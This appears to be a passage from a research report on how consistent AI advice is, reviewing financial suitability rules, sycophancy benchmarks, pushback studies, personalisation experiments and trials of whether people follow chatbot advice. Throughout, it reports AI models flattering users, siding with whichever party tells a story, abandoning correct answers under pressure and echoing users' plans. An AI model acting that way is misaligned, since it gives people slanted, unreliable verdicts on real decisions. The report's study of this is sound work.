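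To separate the effect of gender from the effect of what men and women wrote, Choukhmane and colleagues took requests that did not reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. The female label lowered the recommended share in diversified stock funds by 0.54 points. Requests written by women received a share 0.96 points lower than those written by men, regardless of the label. Labels for race had essentially no effect. Giving the same advice under either gender label would therefore remove only about a third of the combined gap between men and women. Whether to remove the rest depends on whether the differences in their requests reflect different wishes.

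### What suitability rules require

Regulators have long required financial advisers to check that a recommendation suits the client, so they have also had to decide how advisers should handle unreliable answers. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates financial supervision in the European Union, gives the fullest guidance in its *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023). It tells firms to take reasonable steps to ensure that client information is reliable and consistent, without relying too much on clients' self-assessments. Under the guidelines, a firm should look at the information as a whole and contact the client to resolve any important contradiction, such as a cautious attitude to risk combined with ambitious investment goals.

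The guidelines also cover automated advice. An online questionnaire could alert clients when their answers conflict and suggest they reconsider, or flag the conflict for someone at the firm to follow up. Both approaches resemble the clarifying question in the scripted test.

ESMA would also object to the question in the audit. It advises firms to ask clients what level of loss they would accept over a given period, rather than whether they feel comfortable taking risks. A firm that followed this advice would not base a portfolio on a single statement about willingness. Answers to a question about losses might be more stable, though the audit did not test one. The guidelines also make the firm responsible for deciding what is suitable, and the firm should not give the impression that the client does. This gives the firm some licence to question a client's stated wish by asking her about it,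 but not to adjust her answer silently.

US guidance is similar. In a 2016 report on digital investment advice, FINRA, which oversees US brokers, listed resolving contradictory or inconsistent responses among its effective practices. JD Supra quotes FINRA's view that the core principles of building a client profile apply whether the advice comes from a professional or an algorithm. The SEC (2017), the US securities regulator, published staff guidance for robo-advisers, which give investment advice through software. According to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2017), the guidance says robo-advisers should consider whether their questions are clear and whether they have a way to deal with inconsistent responses. InvestmentNews' *SEC provides robo-adviser guidance* adds that a pop-up box could warn clients when an answer conflicts with an earlier one. These staff recommendations did not create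 new rules.

Most of this guidance would not catch the change in the audit. A client who moves from average risk to no risk after two years has not contradicted anything else in her profile, and a firm could treat the new answer as an ordinary update. ESMA does expect the firm to tell her that her profile has changed. It also suggests checking for profiles that change too often or just before an investment, but mainly because a firm might encourage clients to change their answers to make an unsuitable product appear suitable.

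The rules focus on the information behind a recommendation. Bakshi and colleagues propose that a suitability assessment should also report how much the recommendation would change if the client answered again, though they do not argue that existing rules require this. This would be inexpensive, since their main audit and its checks cost about $98 in fees. But someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot may not have even the existing protections. Quartz reports the Georgia researchers' concern that these tools have no fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to act in a client's best interest. The check against earlier answers also works only if the adviser has kept them, and an assistant that starts each conversation afresh has no earlier answers to compare.

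## Quarrels, pushback and memory of the user

Two people in a quarrel can ask for advice about the same facts, whereas a client who changes her answer about risk changes one of the facts behind the advice. A 15-year-old is angry that their mother went to a sports bar for drinks without making dinner, and asks an assistant whether the anger was wrong. The mother asks the same assistant whether she was wrong to go. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) uses this pair as an example of a model telling both people that they were not in the wrong.

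The assistant can properly give the teenager and the mother different advice. It might suggest that the teenager raise the matter calmly and that the mother leave some food next time. The equation for consistent advice does not require these recommendations to match, because they concern different people's actions. But the verdict on any one action, such as whether the mother should have arranged dinner before she left, must be the same whoever asks.

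In real quarrels, the two sides seldom give the same facts, because each leaves things out. An assistant that has heard only a teenager's account of a quarrel with their mother may reasonably reach a verdict that the mother's account would overturn, though it should mention that it has heard only one side. A fair test of consistency therefore needs two accounts that differ as little as possible except in who tells them.

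### How often models clear both sides

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes such a test in a wider study of sycophancy, the tendency to side with or flatter the user beyond what the facts support. Earlier tests mostly checked whether a model would agree with a false statement, but people asking for advice rarely make checkable statements. The researchers therefore used the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the image of themselves that people try to keep up in company. They define social sycophancy as protecting the user's face too much, either by affirming the user or by avoiding any challenge. It includes comforting words, vague guidance, acceptance of a doubtful premise and what they call moral sycophancy, which is taking the user's side whichever side that is.

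The test of moral sycophancy used 1,591 posts from "Am I the Asshole", the Reddit forum that also supplied some of the earlier moral dilemmas. The forum had judged each of these posters not at fault. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other party's point of view, and each model had to judge the narrator of each version as at fault or not at fault. On average, the 11 models found both parties not at fault in 48% of the pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for the small Llama-3-8B.

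A model can clear both sides without contradicting itself. The teenager asked about being angry and the mother asked about going out, and a sensible person might think neither did anything wrong. The forum has a verdict for disputes where nobody is to blame, but the models could not choose it. The rewriting can also add a slant, as when the mother's version calls her night out "much-needed". Some of the 48% may therefore reflect leniency or a response to new details.

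As one remedy, Cheng and colleagues rewrote the stories in the third person, so that the narrator was no longer the user. The share of pairs in which GPT-4o used comforting language towards both sides fell from 69% to 29%, but the share in which it cleared both sides fell only from 40% to 35%. For Llama-3.3-70B, the share in which it cleared both sides stayed at about two-thirds. This suggests that pleasing the user is only part of the explanation, and that the models also tend to accept the narrator's account even when the narrator is not the user. Making an assistant less flattering might therefore not stop its verdicts from depending on who tells the story.

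Klem and Peters repeated the test on newer models in May 2026, using 1,000 of the pairs. They sent each pair through both the API, which gives developers direct access to a model, and the company's consumer app.

| Model | Cleared both sides, API | Cleared both sides, consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

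Chance does not explain these gaps. The researchers put every pair through the apps three times, and 91.4% of pairs gave the same result each time. Companies add instructions to their apps, often to make the assistant warmer, but the researchers could not tell whether these instructions caused the gaps. Klem and Peters suggest that DeepSeek's lower rate in the app may reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony, but that is hard to reconcile with its API having the highest rate of all. Nearly all research on sycophancy uses APIs, and for three of these four models an API test would have understated how often the public gets a verdict that favours the person telling the story.

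Reasoning before answering may help, as it did with the lean towards "no". *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a five-week student project, found less moral sycophancy in DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering.

### What affirming advice does to the person who asks

Several of the same researchers also tested how such advice affects the people who receive it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 US participants. In two, people imagined themselves in a dilemma in which the forum had blamed the poster, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a model set to endorse or disapprove of their actions. Afterwards they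 rated, on seven-point scales, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of endorsement on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
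| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives, but endorsement still raised their sense of being right by 25% and cut their willingness to repair the relationship by 10%. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Neither a warm tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply made a detectable difference to these judgements.

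People preferred the adviser that endorsed them. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it 6% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would come back. A company that trains its assistant on user ratings therefore has a reason to keep it affirming. *ELEPHANT* found signs of this in existing training data, where the replies raters preferred were more comforting and less direct than the ones they rejected.

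The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral adviser, because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. Some of the difference between the two groups may therefore come from criticism making people humbler. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault. A model that disapproves of whoever is asking is as inconsistent as one that endorses them, and it would have pushed some blameless people to apologise. The third experiment is good evidence that a biased adviser influences people, but it can't show which group had the more accurate view of their quarrel afterwards.

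The same paper reports that 11 models endorsed the poster in 51% of 2,000 cases in which the forum had found the poster at fault. The human figure is zero only because the researchers selected posts with that verdict. People who enjoy judging strangers on a forum may also blame more readily than a friend or a counsellor would. If they are too harsh, some of the models' endorsements were sound. Cheng and colleagues accept that the forum may reflect the norms of a particular population, but report that their findings held when they used the judgements of paid online workers instead. The objection applies less to the both-sides test, which relies on the forum only to establish that one party was at fault, and not at all to the live chats, where people discussed their own conflicts.

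### Pushback and what a flip rate hides

Users can also try to change a model's verdict by arguing. Cahyono and Subramanian asked models 100 questions about large decisions, then followed up with one of seven replies. Some replies pressed for a clear answer, some disputed the model's answer, and two asked the model to agree. The models answered on a scale from "no" to "yes", with "need more information" in the middle.

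Requests for agreement had the clearest effect. After "I don't want to do it. Agree with me", GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek's chat model moved towards "no" in over 70% of cases. Most models also moved towards "yes" when the user wanted to go ahead, though o4-mini rarely moved at all. In one exchange, a model needed more information before advising someone to quit a job for their health. It switched to a plain "yes" after being told that most experts gave a different answer, but not what that answer was.

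A change in advice after the user says "I want to do it" is not always a fault. Whether someone wants a child is a strong reason for or against having one, and the assistant has just learned it. The request to agree gives the assistant no further reason to change its advice, but the study always combined that request with the statement of desire, so their effects can't be separated. None of the seven lines simply asked the assistant to answer again, so some of the changes may be normal variation between repeated answers.

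Even a well-controlled flip rate, the share of answers that change under pushback, counts corrections and new errors together. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Both change 20 answers when the user objects, so both have a flip rate of 20%. One changes 20 wrong answers to right ones and finishes with 90 correct, while the other changes 20 right answers to wrong ones and finishes with 50.

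Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured these differences in about 760,000 short exchanges with 11 models. Each exchange consisted of a question, an answer already in the transcript, one line from the user and a request to answer again. A matching exchange left out only the user's line, and subtracting the rate of changed answers in these exchanges removed the changes that would have happened anyway. The questions were 240 short moral scenarios and a set of arithmetic problems. When pressed on the arithmetic, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without showing any new working.

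The kind of objection mattered as much as the model. GPT-5-mini's flip rate rose by 38 percentage points when the user stated the opposite view on a moral scenario with fair confidence, but by only 5 when the user mildly questioned the answer without offering a view. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points, respectively. Across ten models, the rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated. A buyer therefore can't use a single sycophancy score to predict which assistant will keep its answer when a particular user objects.

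Pushback affected close calls most, as wording did in the moral dilemmas. The effect of a confidently stated opposing view was about 40 points larger when a model's own answers to a scenario were divided than when they always agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 92 points on its ten closest calls and 26 points overall. A model can reasonably give way more easily when the reasons are nearly balanced, but if it almost always gives way on close calls, it is repeating the user's own opinion back to them.

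Some flips make advice more consistent. Huang and Zhang also placed in the transcript an answer that the model had given, but only rarely. In nine of ten models, an objection then raised the rate of returning to the usual answer by 32 to 77 points, and the content of the objection hardly mattered. With those models, a user who had received an unusual answer by chance could have made the usual one more likely by objecting.

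Models can abandon correct answers even without social pressure. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed models an argument for a wrong option after they had answered a factual multiple-choice question correctly, with no sign that the user disagreed. Seven models abandoned the right answer in 17.5% to 97.3% of cases. Telling a model that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session raised the rate by 7 percentage points on average and by up to 19, although who wrote an argument has no bearing on whether it is correct. The questions were academic, and arguments about whether to leave a partner are harder to call wrong. Still, evaluators cannot assume that every change of answer after an argument is a reasonable revision.

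Training a model towards a lower flip rate could make it worse, because a model that never changes its answer would score best. Such a model would resist a user's bullying but also ignore her corrections. Huang and Zhang did not modify the models, so their results explain this risk but do not measure it. The closest evidence is about tone. When Cheng and colleagues instructed models to be less affirming in *ELEPHANT*, the models dropped affirmation even where it was appropriate. Adding "when it is appropriate to do so" made them apply the instruction to nearly every question or to almost none.

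For a personal decision with no known right answer, an evaluator can vary what the pushback contains. Suppose an assistant has advised the nurse to stay in her job. In one version she replies "I think you're wrong", in another she says that a second hospital has just offered her a post, and in a third she only asks for the answer again. The bare objection should change the advice hardly more often than the repeated request does, while the job offer should change it often. The comparison can therefore identify both models that give in to mere disagreement and models that ignore relevant new information.

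### The same question with and without a history

Users at least know when they have objected. An assistant may also use what it learned in months of earlier conversations, and this can affect its advice on a subject the user has never raised before.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual assistants. The students averaged 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models dilemmas from the same Reddit forum, either alone, after a student's whole conversation history, or with a short profile drawn from that history, like the ones commercial assistants keep. A language model judged whether each reply found any fault with the person asking.

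With the profile, replies that found no fault rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, so the effect is avoidable. The dilemmas came from strangers, so nothing in a student's history could show who had been in the wrong, and the added context was clearly irrelevant. The profile had no significant effect on Llama 4 Scout, but the full history raised its rate by 25%, and even an invented history raised it by 15%. Part of the change apparently came from having a long conversation before the question rather than from anything the model had learned about the user.

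The students also rated explanations of political topics that two of the models wrote with and without their history. The versions with history reflected a student's views more strongly, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but only where the model had guessed those views correctly. GPT 4.1 Mini guessed them at least roughly right for 71% of students and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. A model that guesses its user's views more accurately can therefore slant its explanations more toward them.

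Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found more mixed results. They gave nine models questions with invented user profiles attached, which included details such as age, job, education and personality. Another model then compared each reply with one written without a profile. On 250 forum dilemmas, the personalised replies were more comforting and more hedged, but blamed the user about as much as the replies written without a profile. On 250 general requests for advice, the personalised replies were again more comforting, and challenged the user's account of the problem more often. In debates, a profile made models more open to the user's position. In a longer test of Qwen3 alone, the model abandoned its position more often when opponents drew on their supposed personal experience.

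The two studies disagree about whether knowing the user changes a model's verdict on a quarrel. Kelley and Riedl rewrote each dilemma in neutral language, which removed much of the narrator's slant. Their user profiles were random combinations of traits, while Jain and colleagues used summaries of real conversations. The studies also tested different models. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, but real assistants work in conditions closer to those of Jain and colleagues, who found that verdicts changed.

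Kelley and Riedl treat the extra challenges as a benefit, since the models were less willing to accept the user's assumptions. Whether a challenge is beneficial depends on what it is based on. If the nurse's profile describes her as disagreeable, an assistant might suggest that she caused her trouble with the new manager, based only on a personality label and with no evidence about the manager. Their separation of tone from substance is more useful, because an assistant can be gentler with one person than with another and still give both the same verdict.

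### A reason the user could accept

Personalisation and inconsistency can look identical, because in both cases two people ask the same question and get different advice. One way to tell them apart is to complete the sentence "I am advising you differently because you..." and ask whether the user could accept the ending as a reason. The quarrel is an easy case, because neither the teenager nor the mother could accept "you were not in the wrong, because you are the one asking". A lawyer's duty to take the client's side doesn't justify an assistant doing the same here, because that duty applies in front of other people, and in private the lawyer is supposed to say how weak the case is.

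The nurse's savings easily pass the test. If the assistant remembers that she has four months of savings and advises her to wait for an offer, she may dislike the advice, but she can see why someone with two years of savings might get different advice. In the equation, her savings are part of the facts, not the context.

Her age could pass or fail the test, because the test applies to the link between a detail and the advice. At 59 she might have a pension that improves if she stays until 60, and she could accept that as a reason to wait. She would have less reason to accept "people of your age find change difficult", which is a generalisation about others when the assistant could ask her directly.

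A user's political views give her no reason to stay in a hospital job or leave it. They could matter if she were considering a post at a clinic whose work she objected to, but then she would presumably mention the objection herself. It is harder to decide how her views should affect explanations of politics. She might welcome an explanation that starts from concerns she already has, but she could not accept that a tax will have different effects because of how she votes. Some of the mirroring that the students noticed may have been a harmless change in starting point, but their ratings cannot distinguish this from a change in the factual claims.

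A user's writing style can justify wording the reply differently, but not changing the recommendation. Short, misspelt messages may call for plainer language. They may also come from someone who is exhausted or frightened, which would be a reason to ask how she is. There was no such reason in the patient messages where typos and extra spaces changed the advice about staying at home.

Users can be poor judges of their own reasons, so their approval is not enough. People readily accept flattering reasons, and participants in the *Science* experiments often described the endorsing model as objective or fair. Users may also reject sound reasons, as a man with gambling debts might if an assistant cited them in advising against a risky investment. Showing users what the advice would have been without the personal detail would help, because they could then judge a specific difference in the advice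 and not just whether the assistant seems to understand them.

The assistant's explanation isn't reliable evidence of what caused the difference, since a language model can give a plausible reason for almost any recommendation. An evaluator has to find the cause by asking the question repeatedly, with and without the detail. Ordinary users are in a weaker position. The nurse can reject "people of your age find change difficult" only if she knows the assistant has stored her age and is using it.

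## How far people act on what an assistant advises

Advice that shifts with irrelevant context would matter less if people ignored it. In the trolley experiment and the *Science* experiments, a chatbot's reply changed what people judged to be right and how willing they were to make peace after a quarrel. These outcomes were mostly judgements and intentions recorded minutes after the advice, whereas someone who asks whether to resign may have weeks to think again, talk to friends or forget the conversation.

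### A trial with a follow-up weeks later

The main evidence on what people do after an assistant advises them comes from a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues reported the first stage in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (November 2025). That stage used one model, GPT-4o, and a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents. By August 2026 the trial covered 6,474 adults and three models, as the Japanese technology writer 山下 reported in *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査* (2026).

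Participants chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered some questions about their situation. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine conditions. In eight, participants discussed their topic with the model for 20 minutes. These eight differed in whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether the instructions called for concrete actions, and whether the model could see the participant's personal details and answers. The ninth group, the control, chatted with the model about their hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, participants reported whether they had followed the advice. About 95% of the first-stage sample returned for this follow-up.

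| | November 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,302 | 6,474 |
| Models | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Followed advice on a personal problem | 75.6% | 74.6% to 79.3% |
| Followed advice from a hobby chat | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| Followed high-stakes advice | over 60% | over 65% |
| Followed advice on a very severe problem | 62% | 64% |
| Model replies flagged as potentially harmful | 0.09% | 0.33% |

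The August figures for severe problems and harmful replies come from *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), a summary on the Japanese personal website ぱふぅ家のホームページ. Participants never saw the flagged replies, because a filter caught them and had the model write new ones. The researchers had also told all participants that the advice came from an LLM and to treat it with caution.

People were least likely to follow advice about careers. In August, 61.4% did, compared with 64.5% for relationships and 70.9% for health. The order was the same in the first stage, although only the gap between health and careers was statistically clear. All these rates are lower than the overall rate, so the breakdown by topic must count people differently, and the order is more informative than the percentages.

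The result for high-stakes advice is the most relevant to consequential decisions. LLM graders read the transcripts and scored how consequential the recommended action was, how hard it would be to reverse and how much time it would take. The researchers combined these scores into a single scale and found no clear difference along it in how often people followed the advice. This counts against the idea that people follow an assistant only on small matters. However, the study did not assign people to receive high- or low-stakes advice, and "high" is relative to this sample, in which people had one short conversation with a model under study conditions and very few transcripts reached the top of the scale. The 65% figure for high-stakes advice therefore does not mean that 65% of people whom a chatbot told to resign did so.

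Personalisation was the only one of the three variations that reliably changed how many people followed the advice. In the first stage, 77.7% did so when the model had their details and 73.6% when it did not. The interval around this four-point difference runs from almost zero to eight points. The personalised model did not make more suggestions per conversation, so quantity is unlikely to explain the effect. The advice may have suited people better, or only seemed to. As the previous section described, a stored profile can sway a model's verdict on a quarrel, and the trial suggests that it can also make people slightly more likely to follow the model's advice.

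The advice brought no lasting gain in well-being. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt worse than those who had chatted about hobbies, but the difference was gone two to three weeks later. People who said they had followed the advice reported feeling better, but so did people who had followed a suggestion about a hobby. A general well-being questionnaire is a coarse measure of the effects of one 20-minute conversation, and it could miss a benefit confined to the problem itself, such as a better-planned job search. The average effect could also be near zero because the advice helped some people and hurt others. Still, a developer cannot use this trial to argue that some instability is acceptable because the advice makes people happier.

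### Why following is not the same as being moved

Suppose the nurse already plans to update her CV at the weekend. She tells an assistant about her job, it suggests that she update her CV, and she does. Three weeks later a researcher asks whether she followed the advice, and she truthfully says yes, although the advice didn't change what she did.

The trial cannot distinguish people who acted only because of the conversation from people who had other reasons to act. Its follow-up also relied on participants' own reports. They had stated right after the chat whether they intended to follow the advice, and some may later have wanted to appear consistent, or helpful to the researchers who were paying them. It is also easy to have followed at least one suggestion from a conversation with six.

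More than half of the people in the control group, who had only chatted about hobbies, also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The gap between the groups was 16 points in the first stage and 19 to 24 points in August. Because the researchers assigned the conditions at random, the type of conversation caused this gap, but the gap doesn't measure the effect of the advice alone. Someone who has just spent 20 minutes discussing a health worry has more reason to do something about it than someone who has been talking about gardening, whatever the model suggests. To isolate the effect of the advice, the trial would have needed another group that discussed the same problems with a model that made no recommendations.

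Measuring the effect of inconsistent advice requires comparing how people act after different recommendations. If an assistant would have told the nurse to stay under one wording and to leave under another, the inconsistency matters if she would have acted differently after the other answer. An experimenter can find this out only by randomly assigning the recommendation people receive, as the trolley experiment did for moral judgements. Asking people whether the advice influenced them is not an adequate substitute, because most participants in that experiment failed to notice its influence.

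### Choices with money attached

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, observed a decision directly. They entered participants in a lottery for £97, asked how much of the prize each would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won, and promised to carry out the winner's decision. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

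Participants rated the chatbot more rational and more trustworthy than the human advisers, and its advice more convincing, by about 0.9 standard deviations in each case. The chatbot also wrote more, averaging 525 words per conversation compared with the humans' 65, and explained its recommendations far more often. Yet the amounts people gave did not differ detectably between those advised by the chatbot and those advised by humans.

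| Adviser | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| Another participant | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| Nobody | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

The results do not rule out that the chatbot moderately swayed people towards keeping the money. People who consulted it averaged £4.60 less than people who consulted nobody, with an uncertainty range from roughly £10 less to £1 more. Maier and colleagues found only weak evidence that the true difference is zero.

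Their transcripts suggest why the advice didn't influence people more. Everyone who received advice had first named a provisional amount, and the chatbot affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. It never openly challenged a plan. People who are encouraged to do what they already planned will do it, rate the adviser highly and report that they followed the advice, so a following rate of 75% and an effect close to zero could both be true. This doesn't prove that the same thing happened in the Security Institute's trial, where people brought problems rather than plans, but it shows that a following rate can be high even when the advice changes little.

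The donation the chatbot favoured depended heavily on whether it was talking to someone. When the researchers put the decision to the model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 attempts, both as a donor and as an adviser. In live conversation it named a figure 64% of the time, averaging £36.70, compared with £35.90 for human advisers who named one. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model arrived at a donation similar to the human advisers' by accommodating the person it was talking to.

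An adviser should take some account of how much a person wants to keep, since telling everyone to give away everything would be consistent but not very useful. But the chatbot's suggestions varied widely around their average, and if they tracked the first amount each person mentioned, two people in the same position would receive different advice because one started with £10 and the other with £50. An evaluator who tested the model only with the direct question would have found its answers perfectly stable and learned almost nothing about the advice people received.

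A chatbot that argues for one option can strongly influence what people choose. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. The share who chose the better fund rose by over 20 percentage points when the chatbot promoted it and fell by almost 30 when the chatbot promoted the worse one, a difference of roughly 50 points. Presenting the chatbot as a bank's and disclosing the bank's interest did not weaken its influence. Human advisers with a financial incentive to promote a fund were less effective than the chatbot.

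Advice appears to have changed pension choices less. *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, an August 2026 experiment with 400 people, measured how far each person's portfolio was from the AI's recommendation before and after they saw it. For each extra unit of distance at the start, people ended 0.925 units further from the recommendation. That figure would have been zero if everyone had adopted the recommendation, so most people seem to have stayed close to the portfolio they began with. Neither using GPT-4o nor including a rationale made a detectable difference.

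These results are consistent with each other if influence depends on how settled the person already is and whether the adviser pushes in a direction of its own. The fund buyers had presumably never thought about either fund, and their chatbot pushed them towards one. The donors already had a figure in mind, which their chatbot mostly agreed with. The biases in the earlier sections fall somewhere between these cases. A model that leans towards "no", or that grows more cautious when it reads about failure, is not repeating the user's plan, but nobody has instructed it to persuade either. No experiment described here measured what people do after such advice.

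### Asking again and again

A single conversation may also be a poor guide to how people respond to an assistant they use regularly. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model kept no information from one day to the next. A second group's model received a running summary of the earlier conversations, and a third group's received a summary of a long questionnaire about the participant's personality, life events and circumstances.

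The researchers expected personalisation to matter, but people's sense of the model's competence and usefulness, and of their own closeness to it, changed over the five days mainly because they kept using it, whether or not it knew anything about them. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and what they disclosed. These effects differed between a model that remembers past conversations and one that works from a profile, so the two are not interchangeable. Consulting the AI could also change how willing people said they were to seek advice from others. If users get into the habit of asking an assistant instead of a friend, they lose one of the few ways of noticing that the assistant's advice was odd.

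Akbulut and colleagues' finding that personalisation had little effect on these perceptions does not contradict the Security Institute's trial, in which the rate of following advice rose from 73.6% to 77.7%. That rise is equivalent to only about 0.1 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues planned their study to detect differences of about 0.3 and had fewer participants than planned, so it could easily have missed an effect that small. Their study also measured perceptions, while the trial measured whether people followed advice. They cite an earlier trial in which access to past chats made people see the AI more as a friend than a tool but did not change their social and emotional health.

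The study also lacked a group that didn't talk to a model, so it cannot fully separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of answering the same survey five days in a row. The model opened each session with an assigned topic, such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained relationship, and participants who missed a day dropped out. People who bring their own crisis to an assistant may respond quite differently.

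The best evidence on people's habits outside experiments is in *LLMs as Oracles*, which looks for messages that treat an LLM as an all-knowing authority on subjective personal questions. It classifies these messages by what users hand over, from beliefs and moral judgements to decisions and actions. Besides the donated chat histories described earlier, Cheng and colleagues analysed 68,000 prompts from two public collections, WildChat and ThoughtTrace. Oracle use rose there too between 2023 and 2026, and was more common among younger users.

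People who donated their chat histories were often unaware that they asked an LLM for verdicts, and expressed dissatisfaction when the researchers' tool showed them. Part of the mismatch could be disagreement about labels, since a language model classified the messages and some donors may have regarded a "Should I?" message as thinking aloud. But if people underestimate how often they ask for a verdict, surveys that rely on memory probably undercount these requests, and people's reports of how they used the answers deserve some doubt too.

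*LLMs as Oracles* also contrasts modern assistants with the oracle at Delphi. Supplicants travelled a long way for an ambiguous answer and had to work out its meaning themselves. An assistant is always available and gives specific answers, which removes much of that deliberation. The ambiguity was useful because a person who must interpret an answer can bring in her own reasons, and the exact wording of her question then matters less to what she does.

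People still use some judgement when they receive advice. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments on moral advice in which participants seldom adopted recommendations that came with bad justifications. But this judgement does little to protect them from inconsistent advice, because a fluent model can justify either answer well, as ChatGPT did with the trolley problem.

### Rough numbers for 1,000 users

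Suppose 1,000 people each ask an assistant about a decision and state the odds as the chance of success. Each could just as well have stated them as the chance of failure. In the gain-loss benchmark, that switch changed the category of the recommendation in 32.4% of comparisons and reversed it in 0.63%. Suppose also that 75% of people follow the advice they get, roughly the lowest rate in the August version of the trial. Then

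1,000 × 0.75 × 0.324 = 243

1,000 × 0.75 × 0.0063 ≈ 5

About 243 people would follow advice that would have fallen into a different category under the other wording, and about five would follow advice that the other wording would have reversed. Any estimate of how many people unstable advice affects therefore depends mainly on which kind of change it counts.

Both numbers are illustrative upper bounds, because almost every correction lowers them. The most important correction is to the 75%, which includes everyone who would have done the same thing without the advice. If only one person in five acts *because* of the recommendation, the numbers fall to about 65 and one. One in five is an assumption based roughly on the gap between the trial's advice and hobby groups. The donation experiment would support a lower figure, and the fund experiment perhaps a higher one.

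The 32.4% is also on the high side. In the benchmark's repeated runs, identical prompts produced different categories about 7% of the time. Subtracting those seven points lowers 243 to about 190. The benchmark also included only questions with stated odds, which many personal decisions lack, and it always compared two opposite wordings.

It is also unclear what it means to follow "uncertain", and nearly all the category changes were to or from that answer. A student who hears "no" will keep her job, and one who hears "I'm not sure" may keep it too, so a different recommendation may not change what she does. The count of five avoids this problem because it includes only changes between "yes" and "no", which call for different actions. However, it leaves out anyone who would have resigned after hearing "yes" but not after hearing "uncertain".

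The multiplication assumes that people follow changeable advice as often as other advice. They might follow it less if close calls produce lukewarm replies. If they followed it more, the totals could exceed the practical bounds of 243 and five, up to mathematical limits of 324 and about six if everyone followed it.

Asking often could raise a person's chance of getting at least one recommendation that depends on the wording. If each decision carried an independent 32.4% chance of a category change, a person who brought five such decisions to an assistant would have an 86% chance of at least one change. The chance of at least one reversal would be about 3%. One person's decisions are not independent, however, since someone who dwells on failure will probably word all five questions that way.

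## What the ethics of nudging says about accidental influence

Presumably no developer decided that an assistant should grow more cautious when people mention failure, or should answer "no" to both of the nurse's questions. These influences are by-products of training, whereas the literature on nudging is mostly about influences that somebody chose. Its tests still help explain what is wrong with unchosen influences, although some of them fail in informative ways.

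### Why some dish has to come first

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the idea of nudging famous in *Nudge* (2008) with an invented example. Carolyn, who runs the food service for a city's schools, finds that rearranging the dishes, without changing the menu, can raise or lower how much of an item the children eat by up to 25%. If she puts fruit at eye level, she is nudging them. A nudge predictably changes what people do through the way a choice is presented. It doesn't forbid any option, as a ban on junk food would, or change incentives much, and people can avoid it with little effort or expense.

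Carolyn cannot avoid influencing what the children choose, because some dish has to come first. She could choose the order at random, which Thaler and Sunstein call "in one sense neutral", but then the children at some schools would eat worse than others for no good reason. She also cannot serve what the children would choose on their own, because their choices depend on the order. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) had already concluded that where some arrangement is unavoidable and people lack firm preferences, planners should ask which influence would do people the most good, rather than whether to influence them.

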